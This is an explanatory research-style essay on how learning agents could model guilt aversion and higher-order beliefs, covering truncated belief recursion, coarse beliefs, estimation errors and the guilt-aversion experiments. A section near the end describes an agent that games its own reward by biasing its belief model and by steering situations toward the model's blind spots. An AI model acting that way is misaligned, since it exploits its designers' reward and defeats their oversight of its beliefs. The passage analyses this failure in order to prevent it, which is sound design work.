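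Learning from punishments comes closer to capturing people's expectations than inequity aversion does, because punishment is evidence of what people think others ought to do, though it is weaker evidence of what they think others will do. Suppose two groups punish grabbing equally often and equally severely. In one, people trust each other to share and punish the rare grab because it surprises them. In the other, people expect grabbing and punish only some of it. A classifier trained on the punishments alone would treat the two groups alike, although α is high in the first and low in the second. It would also learn nothing about an act that everyone avoids for fear of punishment, because nobody is ever punished for it.

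## How much is lost when beliefs are estimated and the recursion is cut short?

A learning agent has to use a simplified model of what the other player believes. It includes only a few levels of beliefs about beliefs, and the agent estimates most of them from little evidence. The resulting loss depends mainly on the motive the designer wants the agent to have.

### Motives that need more layers

The guilt used so far needs only two layers of belief, α and β. Battigalli and Dufwenberg also defined guilt from blame, which *Surprising Gifts* (Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner, 2015) contrasts with this simple guilt. A player who feels guilt from blame cares how much others think he was willing to let them down.

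Bob's willingness to let Ann down depends on β, because he can't knowingly disappoint someone he thinks expects nothing. Ann's opinion of his willingness is therefore a belief about β. Her estimate of β, written δ (delta), is a third-order belief. In a simplified version of the motive, grabbing is worth 4 − 5δ to Bob. He can't observe δ either, so he has to estimate it, and his estimate is a fourth-order belief.

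Suppose Ann was 90% sure that Bob would share, and Bob knew this, so α and β are both 0.9. But Ann thinks Bob believed she was pessimistic, and δ is 0.2. Grabbing is worth −0.5 to Bob under simple guilt, so he shares, but it is worth 3 under guilt from blame, so he grabs. A program that keeps two layers of beliefs has no variable for δ, and if it used β instead, it would share in both cases.

In an equilibrium of this game, everyone's beliefs are correct, so α, β and δ are equal and using β in place of δ makes no difference. The missing layers matter while the players are still learning about each other, or when one of them doesn't know what the other has been told.

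People seem to respond to this deeper layer. In one dictator game experiment, Khalmetski and colleagues told dictators what their recipients expected, but only some recipients knew that the dictator had this information. The others couldn't tell whether a dictator who gave little had deliberately disappointed them. Their model predicts that dictators give less to recipients who don't know, and the results supported this.

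### When the missing layers have a limit

For some motives, a designer can calculate the most that the missing layers could matter. Suppose Bob's utility is his own money plus θ times what he thinks Ann's utility is, and hers is her money plus θ times what she thinks his is. Here θ is the weight on the other player's utility, not a sensitivity to guilt. If b is Bob's money, a is Ann's, and both estimate correctly, substituting each utility into the other gives

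Bob's utility = b + θa + θ²b + θ³a + …

If Bob's own money is layer 0, layer k has a weight of θᵏ. A program that stops after K layers leaves out weights of θᴷ, θᴷ⁺¹ and so on, which add up to θᴷ/(1 − θ). Its error is at most that total times the largest amount of money involved. With θ = 0.5 and K = 4, the error is at most 0.0625/0.5 = 0.125 times that amount.

In the trust game with θ = 0.5, the calculation gives:

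| Layers kept | Value of sharing | Value of grabbing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 5 |
| All | 4 | 5.33 |

With four layers, the error for sharing is 0.25, which equals its limit of 0.125 × 2. The error for grabbing is 0.33, which is below its limit of 0.125 × 4 = 0.5.

Errors in the values don't always change choices. The full sum is (b + θa)/(1 − θ²), which ranks outcomes the same way as the first two layers alone, or any even number of layers. An odd number gives Bob's own money too much weight. With all the layers, he would give up to 50 cents for Ann to gain a dollar, but with three layers he would give up only 40.

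The limit is useful only if θ is well below 1. With θ = 0.9, stopping after four layers could produce an error of up to 6.6 times the largest sum, and lowering that limit to 0.125 times the largest sum would take 42 layers.

In *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2006) prove a similar result for ordinary games in which players are unsure about some fact. In their first example, two firms choose how much to produce without knowing demand. Each firm produces half a unit less for every extra unit it expects from the other. A firm's output therefore depends on half its own estimate of demand, minus a quarter of what it thinks the other firm's estimate is, plus an eighth of the next layer of beliefs, and so on. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the first k layers determine a firm's output to within 1/2ᵏ.

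The general condition is that when a player's beliefs about the others' actions change, her best response changes by at most b times as much, where b is below 1. Layers of belief beyond the kth can then change her action by at most a constant times bᵏ.

This theorem doesn't cover guilt, because it concerns beliefs about a fixed fact and its players don't care about beliefs for their own sake. The trust game would also fail the theorem's condition, because even a tiny change in β makes Bob's best response jump from grabbing to sharing when β passes 0.4.

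### When there is no limit

Deeper layers can matter more than shallow ones. In another example from Weinstein and Yildiz, each player wants her action to equal an unknown quantity plus b times the other player's action. The kth layer of expectations then has a weight of bᵏ⁻¹, which grows with depth if b is above 1. With b = 2, Ann's own expectation of the quantity has a weight of 1, while the fifth layer has a weight of 16. Someone who modelled the first four layers perfectly and guessed the rest could predict her action very badly.

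In some games, no finite number of layers is enough. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game whose equilibria change completely if this chain stops at any point, however late. According to *Uncertain Rationality, Depth of Reasoning and Robustness in Games with Incomplete Information*, Weinstein and Yildiz later showed that such abrupt changes are common. Whenever a player has several reasonable actions given her beliefs, there are very similar beliefs under which she has only one.

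Psychological games can have the same problem. In *Language-based Games*, Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only as a complete surprise. He would rather not propose if she so much as suspects it. He would also rather not if she suspects that he thinks she suspects it, and so on without end. If she has no suspicion at any level, he prefers to propose. Suppose both are rational, both believe this about each other, and so on. The paper proves that Bob then has no reasonable choice:

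1. Suppose Alice has no suspicion at any level. Then she is sure that Bob won't propose.
2. She believes he is rational, so she must think he has a reason not to propose. The only possible reason is that he thinks she may have a suspicion at some level.
3. But if she thinks he may think this, she has a suspicion one level deeper, which contradicts step 1.
4. So Alice must have a suspicion at some level. If we follow the chain of what each thinks possible, it ends in a situation where a rational Bob proposes. He would do that only if he thought she might have no suspicion at all, which steps 1 to 3 have ruled out.

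The proof fails if Bob ignores every suspicion deeper than some level K, because the suspicion in step 3 may then be at level K + 1 and no longer count. The paper also shows that a game always has a reasonable choice if each player's utility depends on finitely many statements, as Bob's now does. A program with a cut-off would therefore find an answer, however large K is, even though the original problem has none. Few real motives depend on suspicions at every level, but the example rules out a general formula for the loss.

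### What another layer is worth in competition

*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) simulated how much an agent that only wants to win gains from modelling another layer of beliefs. It used four games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Three were versions of rock-paper-scissors. In the fourth, Limited Bidding, each player has five tokens numbered 1 to 5 and plays one in each of five rounds, using each token only once. The higher number wins the round.

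The simplest agent in these simulations predicts its opponent's next move from the opponent's past moves. The next agent also considers what it would do in the opponent's position, which requires estimating what the opponent expects it to do. Each further agent adds another layer of this reasoning, and every agent learns from experience how far to trust each layer's prediction. This paper also numbers its agents from zero, so its "first-order" agent has second-order beliefs.

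Each agent played against an opponent with one layer fewer. The table gives the results for Limited Bidding, on a scale from −1 (the opponent gets the highest possible score) to 1 (the agent does):

| Agent's deepest belief | Opponent's deepest belief | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | First-order | Clear advantage |
| Third-order | Second-order | Clear advantage, but 0.13 smaller on average |
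| Fourth-order | Third-order | Barely ahead, and above 0.1 only if the opponent never learns |
| Fifth-order | Fourth-order | No advantage |

The pattern was similar in rock-paper-scissors. De Weerd and colleagues suspected that three moves left too little room for deep reasoning, so they tried a version with five. The gains still shrank after the third-order agent.

Their explanation is that the opponent becomes harder to predict. A fourth-order agent soon plays in a way that its third-order opponent can't predict, so she loses confidence in her model and goes back to simple play. When the agent adjusts to exploit this, her predictions become accurate again and her confidence returns. Because she keeps changing her strategy, the agent has no stable behavior to predict with its extra layer of reasoning.

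These results suggest that two or three layers capture most of the benefit of predicting an opponent. But the agents' scores depended only on who won, so the results don't show that two or three layers are enough for a belief-dependent motive. A Bob who feels guilt from blame needs a fourth-order belief to evaluate his own action, even if that belief doesn't improve his predictions.

A designer can also estimate how often an agent would meet someone who reasons more deeply than it can represent. Zhu and colleagues assume that players' levels of reasoning follow a Poisson distribution, in which level k has probability e^(−λ) λᵏ/k! and λ is the average level. If this assumption holds and the average is 1.4, about 5% of players are above level 3.

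### Coarse beliefs

A designer can store each belief less precisely instead of dropping layers. *Language-based Games* replaces probabilities with a list of true-or-false statements, such as "Alice is certain that Bob will propose". A player's utility can depend only on what these statements express.

In the paper's simplest example, Bob gets 1 if he proposes when Alice isn't expecting it or holds back when she is, and 0 otherwise. The version with probabilities gives him 1 − α for proposing and α for holding back, where α is the probability she assigns to a proposal. According to the paper, the first version may describe people better, since someone like Alice probably thinks of a proposal as unlikely, likely or certain rather than giving it an exact number.

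In the coarse version, Bob's utility still depends on Alice's beliefs, but the game can lose its equilibrium. With probabilities, the game has an equilibrium in which Bob proposes half the time, since α is then 0.5 and both choices are worth 0.5. With the single statement, if Bob proposes half the time, Alice isn't certain that he will. Proposing is then worth 1 and holding back 0, so he would always propose. But then she would be certain and he would hold back, so no frequency of proposing gives an equilibrium. The weaker requirement of a reasonable choice can still be met, because the game has finitely many statements.

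Statements about certainty also fit badly with agents that learn from counts. *Language-based Games* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which Alice resents low expectations. Defecting is worth −1 to her if Bob is certain that she will defect, and at least 1 if he has any doubt. Suppose Bob estimates the probability that she will defect as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of times she has defected in n rounds. After a thousand defections in a row, his estimate is 99.9%. It never reaches 100%, so her resentment never affects her payoff.

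For guilt, a better choice of statement avoids most of the loss. If Bob knows α, his decision depends only on whether it is above 0.4, so replacing α with the statement "Ann thinks Bob is more than 40% likely to share" doesn't change any of his choices. If the designer sets the boundary at 50% instead, Bob chooses wrongly only when α is between 0.4 and 0.5, and he then loses at most 0.5. But the right boundary changes with the payoffs and with Bob's sensitivity to guilt, so an agent that plays many different games would need many statements.

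### Errors in the estimate

Most designers can't observe α, so they would have to calculate Bob's reward from β. His reward for grabbing then reflects what he thinks Ann believes, even if he is wrong. The table shows what some errors cost, measured by Ann's actual belief:

| α | β | Bob's choice | Better choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | Grab | Share | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | Share | Grab | 0.5 |
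| 0.9 | 0.7 | Share | Share | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | Grab | Share | 2.5 |

An error in β affects Bob's payoff only if α and β are on opposite sides of 0.4, and it then lowers the payoff by 5 times the distance between α and 0.4. Suppose α is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and β differs from it by up to 0.2 in either direction. Bob chooses wrongly 10% of the time and loses about 0.03 per round on average. If α is always between 0.3 and 0.5, he chooses wrongly 37.5% of the time, though his average loss is only about 0.08. Random errors therefore lower Bob's payoff fairly little in this game.

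Persistent errors are more serious, because Bob can't detect them from his reward. In the first row of the table, he records 2.5 for grabbing, as he predicted, although the guilt formula would give 1.5 using Ann's real belief. More training on this reward would only reinforce his mistake, so he needs evidence from Ann to correct it.

In the type-based method, an agent lists possible behaviours, or types, for the other agents and updates the probability of each as it watches them act. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, found that the probabilities an agent starts with can significantly affect its payoffs even in the long run. They also found that an agent can complete its task optimally with inaccurate types, but roughly, the interaction has to unfold the same way under those types as under the true ones.

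That is reassuring for an agent that cares only about the task. But if the rules make Ann trust Bob every time, she behaves the same whether she expects him to share or to grab. Mistaking one expectation for the other does no harm to an ordinary agent, but it can lower a guilt-averse agent's reward by 2.5 a round. Albrecht and colleagues also give a statistical test that detects wrong types during play by comparing their predictions with the observed actions, but it would miss this mistake because both types predict the same actions.

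### Estimates projected from the agent's own behaviour

When evidence is scarce, an agent can use itself as a model of the other player. The agents in de Weerd and colleagues' simulations did this by assuming that their opponents learned as fast as they did. The assumption was usually wrong, but it did little harm in rock-paper-scissors. In Limited Bidding, the second-order agent did best when the assumption was right, but it still came out ahead on average when the assumption was wrong, unless the agent itself learned very slowly.

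Projection is riskier for a guilt-averse agent. Suppose Bob plans to grab and assumes that Ann, like him, regards grabbing as normal. He sets β at 0.1, so grabbing seems to be worth 3.5. If her α is really 0.9, grabbing is worth −0.5. If Bob planned to share instead, he would set β high and feel bound to share. In both cases he would appear to be acting on Ann's expectations, but he would have derived them from his own plan.

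Economists have faced this problem in testing whether people are averse to guilt. In several early experiments, participants who said they thought the other player expected more were also more generous. This fits both the guilt formula and the false consensus effect, a tendency to assume that other people think as we do. A generous person may think that most people are generous and conclude that others expect generosity.

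*Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, working paper 2007, journal article 2010) separated the two explanations by telling participants what the other player actually expected. In the first experiment, dictators divided 120 Swedish kronor (about 15 dollars) between themselves and a recipient. Each recipient first guessed the average gift, with a prize for the best guess. Recipients didn't know that the dictators would see their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

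Recipients expected 32% of the money on average and received 24%. Across 84 pairs, the correlation between the recipient's guess and the gift was −0.075, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.497). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.14, which rules out a strong positive relationship but not a weak one. Correlations were also close to zero in two further experiments with trust games, one of them almost identical to the game in which Charness and Dufwenberg had found evidence of guilt aversion. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that guilt aversion played little part in these games and that false consensus may explain the earlier findings.

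Khalmetski and colleagues repeated the dictator experiment and also found no correlation between dictators' gifts and recipients' guesses. But they asked each dictator how much he would give at many levels of expectation, and many dictators did respond to expectations, in opposite directions. Some gave more to recipients who expected more, as guilt would lead them to do. Others gave more to recipients who expected less, perhaps because they enjoyed exceeding expectations and low ones are easier to exceed. If one dictator raises his gift from 20 to 40 kronor as expectations rise and another lowers his from 40 to 20, the average gift stays at 30 throughout.

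They also criticised the original design because a dictator who learns that the experimenters withheld information from recipients may wonder what they are hiding from him. When Khalmetski and colleagues ran new versions in which everyone had the same information about who would learn what, their main results held.

Other evidence gives less support to guilt as an explanation. Khalmetski and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which Vanberg concluded that people keep promises mainly because they prefer to keep their word, not because they want to meet expectations. A university's *Management Summary Research Study „Guilt and Fairness“* describes a trust experiment with 128 participants, designed so that guilt and inequity aversion predicted opposite effects. When the first player had more at stake, the share of second players who cooperated fell from 44.1% to 20.3%. According to the summary,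 this strongly supports inequity aversion.

This dispute matters to designers of learning agents because a model trained on people's choices and stated beliefs could fit the false consensus effect as if it were guilt. To test whether an agent responds to expectations, a designer should tell the same agent about several different expectations and see whether its choice changes, because averaging over many agents could hide the effect, as it did with the dictators.

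### Can an agent profit from a biased belief model?

The errors so far were accidental. But if Bob's reward for grabbing is 4 − 5β, he can also raise it by believing that Ann expects less. Whether he learns to do this depends on how the designer trains the model that produces β.

Suppose one neural network chooses Bob's actions and also produces β, and the training algorithm adjusts the whole network to increase his reward. Whenever he grabs, lowering β by 0.1 raises the reward by 0.5. Training therefore pushes β towards zero, and Bob ends up grabbing and getting a reward of 4 whatever Ann believes.

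A penalty for inaccurate beliefs reduces this bias but does not remove it. Suppose the algorithm also subtracts L(β − α)², where L is the strength of the penalty. If Bob grabs, the best β for him is α − 5/(2L), which is 0.25 below α when L = 10. If α is 0.5, he sets β at 0.25 and gets 4 − 1.25 = 2.75, minus a penalty of 0.625. That leaves 2.125, which is more than the 2 he would get by sharing, so he grabs. With accurate beliefs he would share whenever α is above 0.4, but with this penalty he shares only when α is above 0.525. Raising L to 100 lowers the threshold to about 0.41.

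The usual way to prevent this is to train the belief model only on its prediction errors, so that the reward can't change it. Bob's network then can't lower β just because a lower value brings more reward. The belief model also must not share reward-trained layers with the rest of the network, or the bias may return through them.

Separate training doesn't stop Bob from learning to seek out situations where the model happens to be wrong. Suppose α is 0.8 everywhere, and the model estimates it correctly when Ann is talking but puts it at 0.2 when she is silent. Sharing is always worth 2. Grabbing seems to be worth 0 when she is talking and 3 when she is silent. If Bob can influence whether she talks, he will learn to keep her quiet and then grab.

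The designer would therefore have to keep checking the model in the situations that Bob's policy leads to, for instance by asking Ann what she expects.

### How accurate are current models?

Published figures give little evidence of whether a program could estimate α or β well enough. The scores mentioned earlier, 88.67% for *AutoToM* and 62.67% for the best language model alone, are for systems from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Zhu and colleagues list several recent tests of theory of mind in language models, including some with several agents and some with open-ended tasks. They complain that this work still lacks precise definitions for the multi-agent case. They also warn that in their own framework an agent's beliefs about others may never settle.

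Deeper beliefs are likely to be harder to estimate, because an error at any layer can make the result wrong. If each layer were a separate question and errors were independent, a system with 88.67% accuracy would get two layers right 79% of the time and four layers 62% of the time. At 62.67% accuracy, the figures would be 39% and 15%. Real errors are probably not independent, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly accuracy could fall.

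The accuracy Bob needs from a belief model depends on what he would do without one. Suppose α is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and he uses a model to estimate which. If the estimate is wrongly 0.2, he grabs and loses 2. If it is wrongly 0.8, he shares and loses 1. Compared with perfect knowledge, he would lose about 0.17 per round with a model that is 88.67% accurate and 0.56 with one that is 62.67% accurate. If he ignored Ann's beliefs and always shared, he would lose 1 half the time, or 0.5 per round. In this example, a belief model helps only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time.
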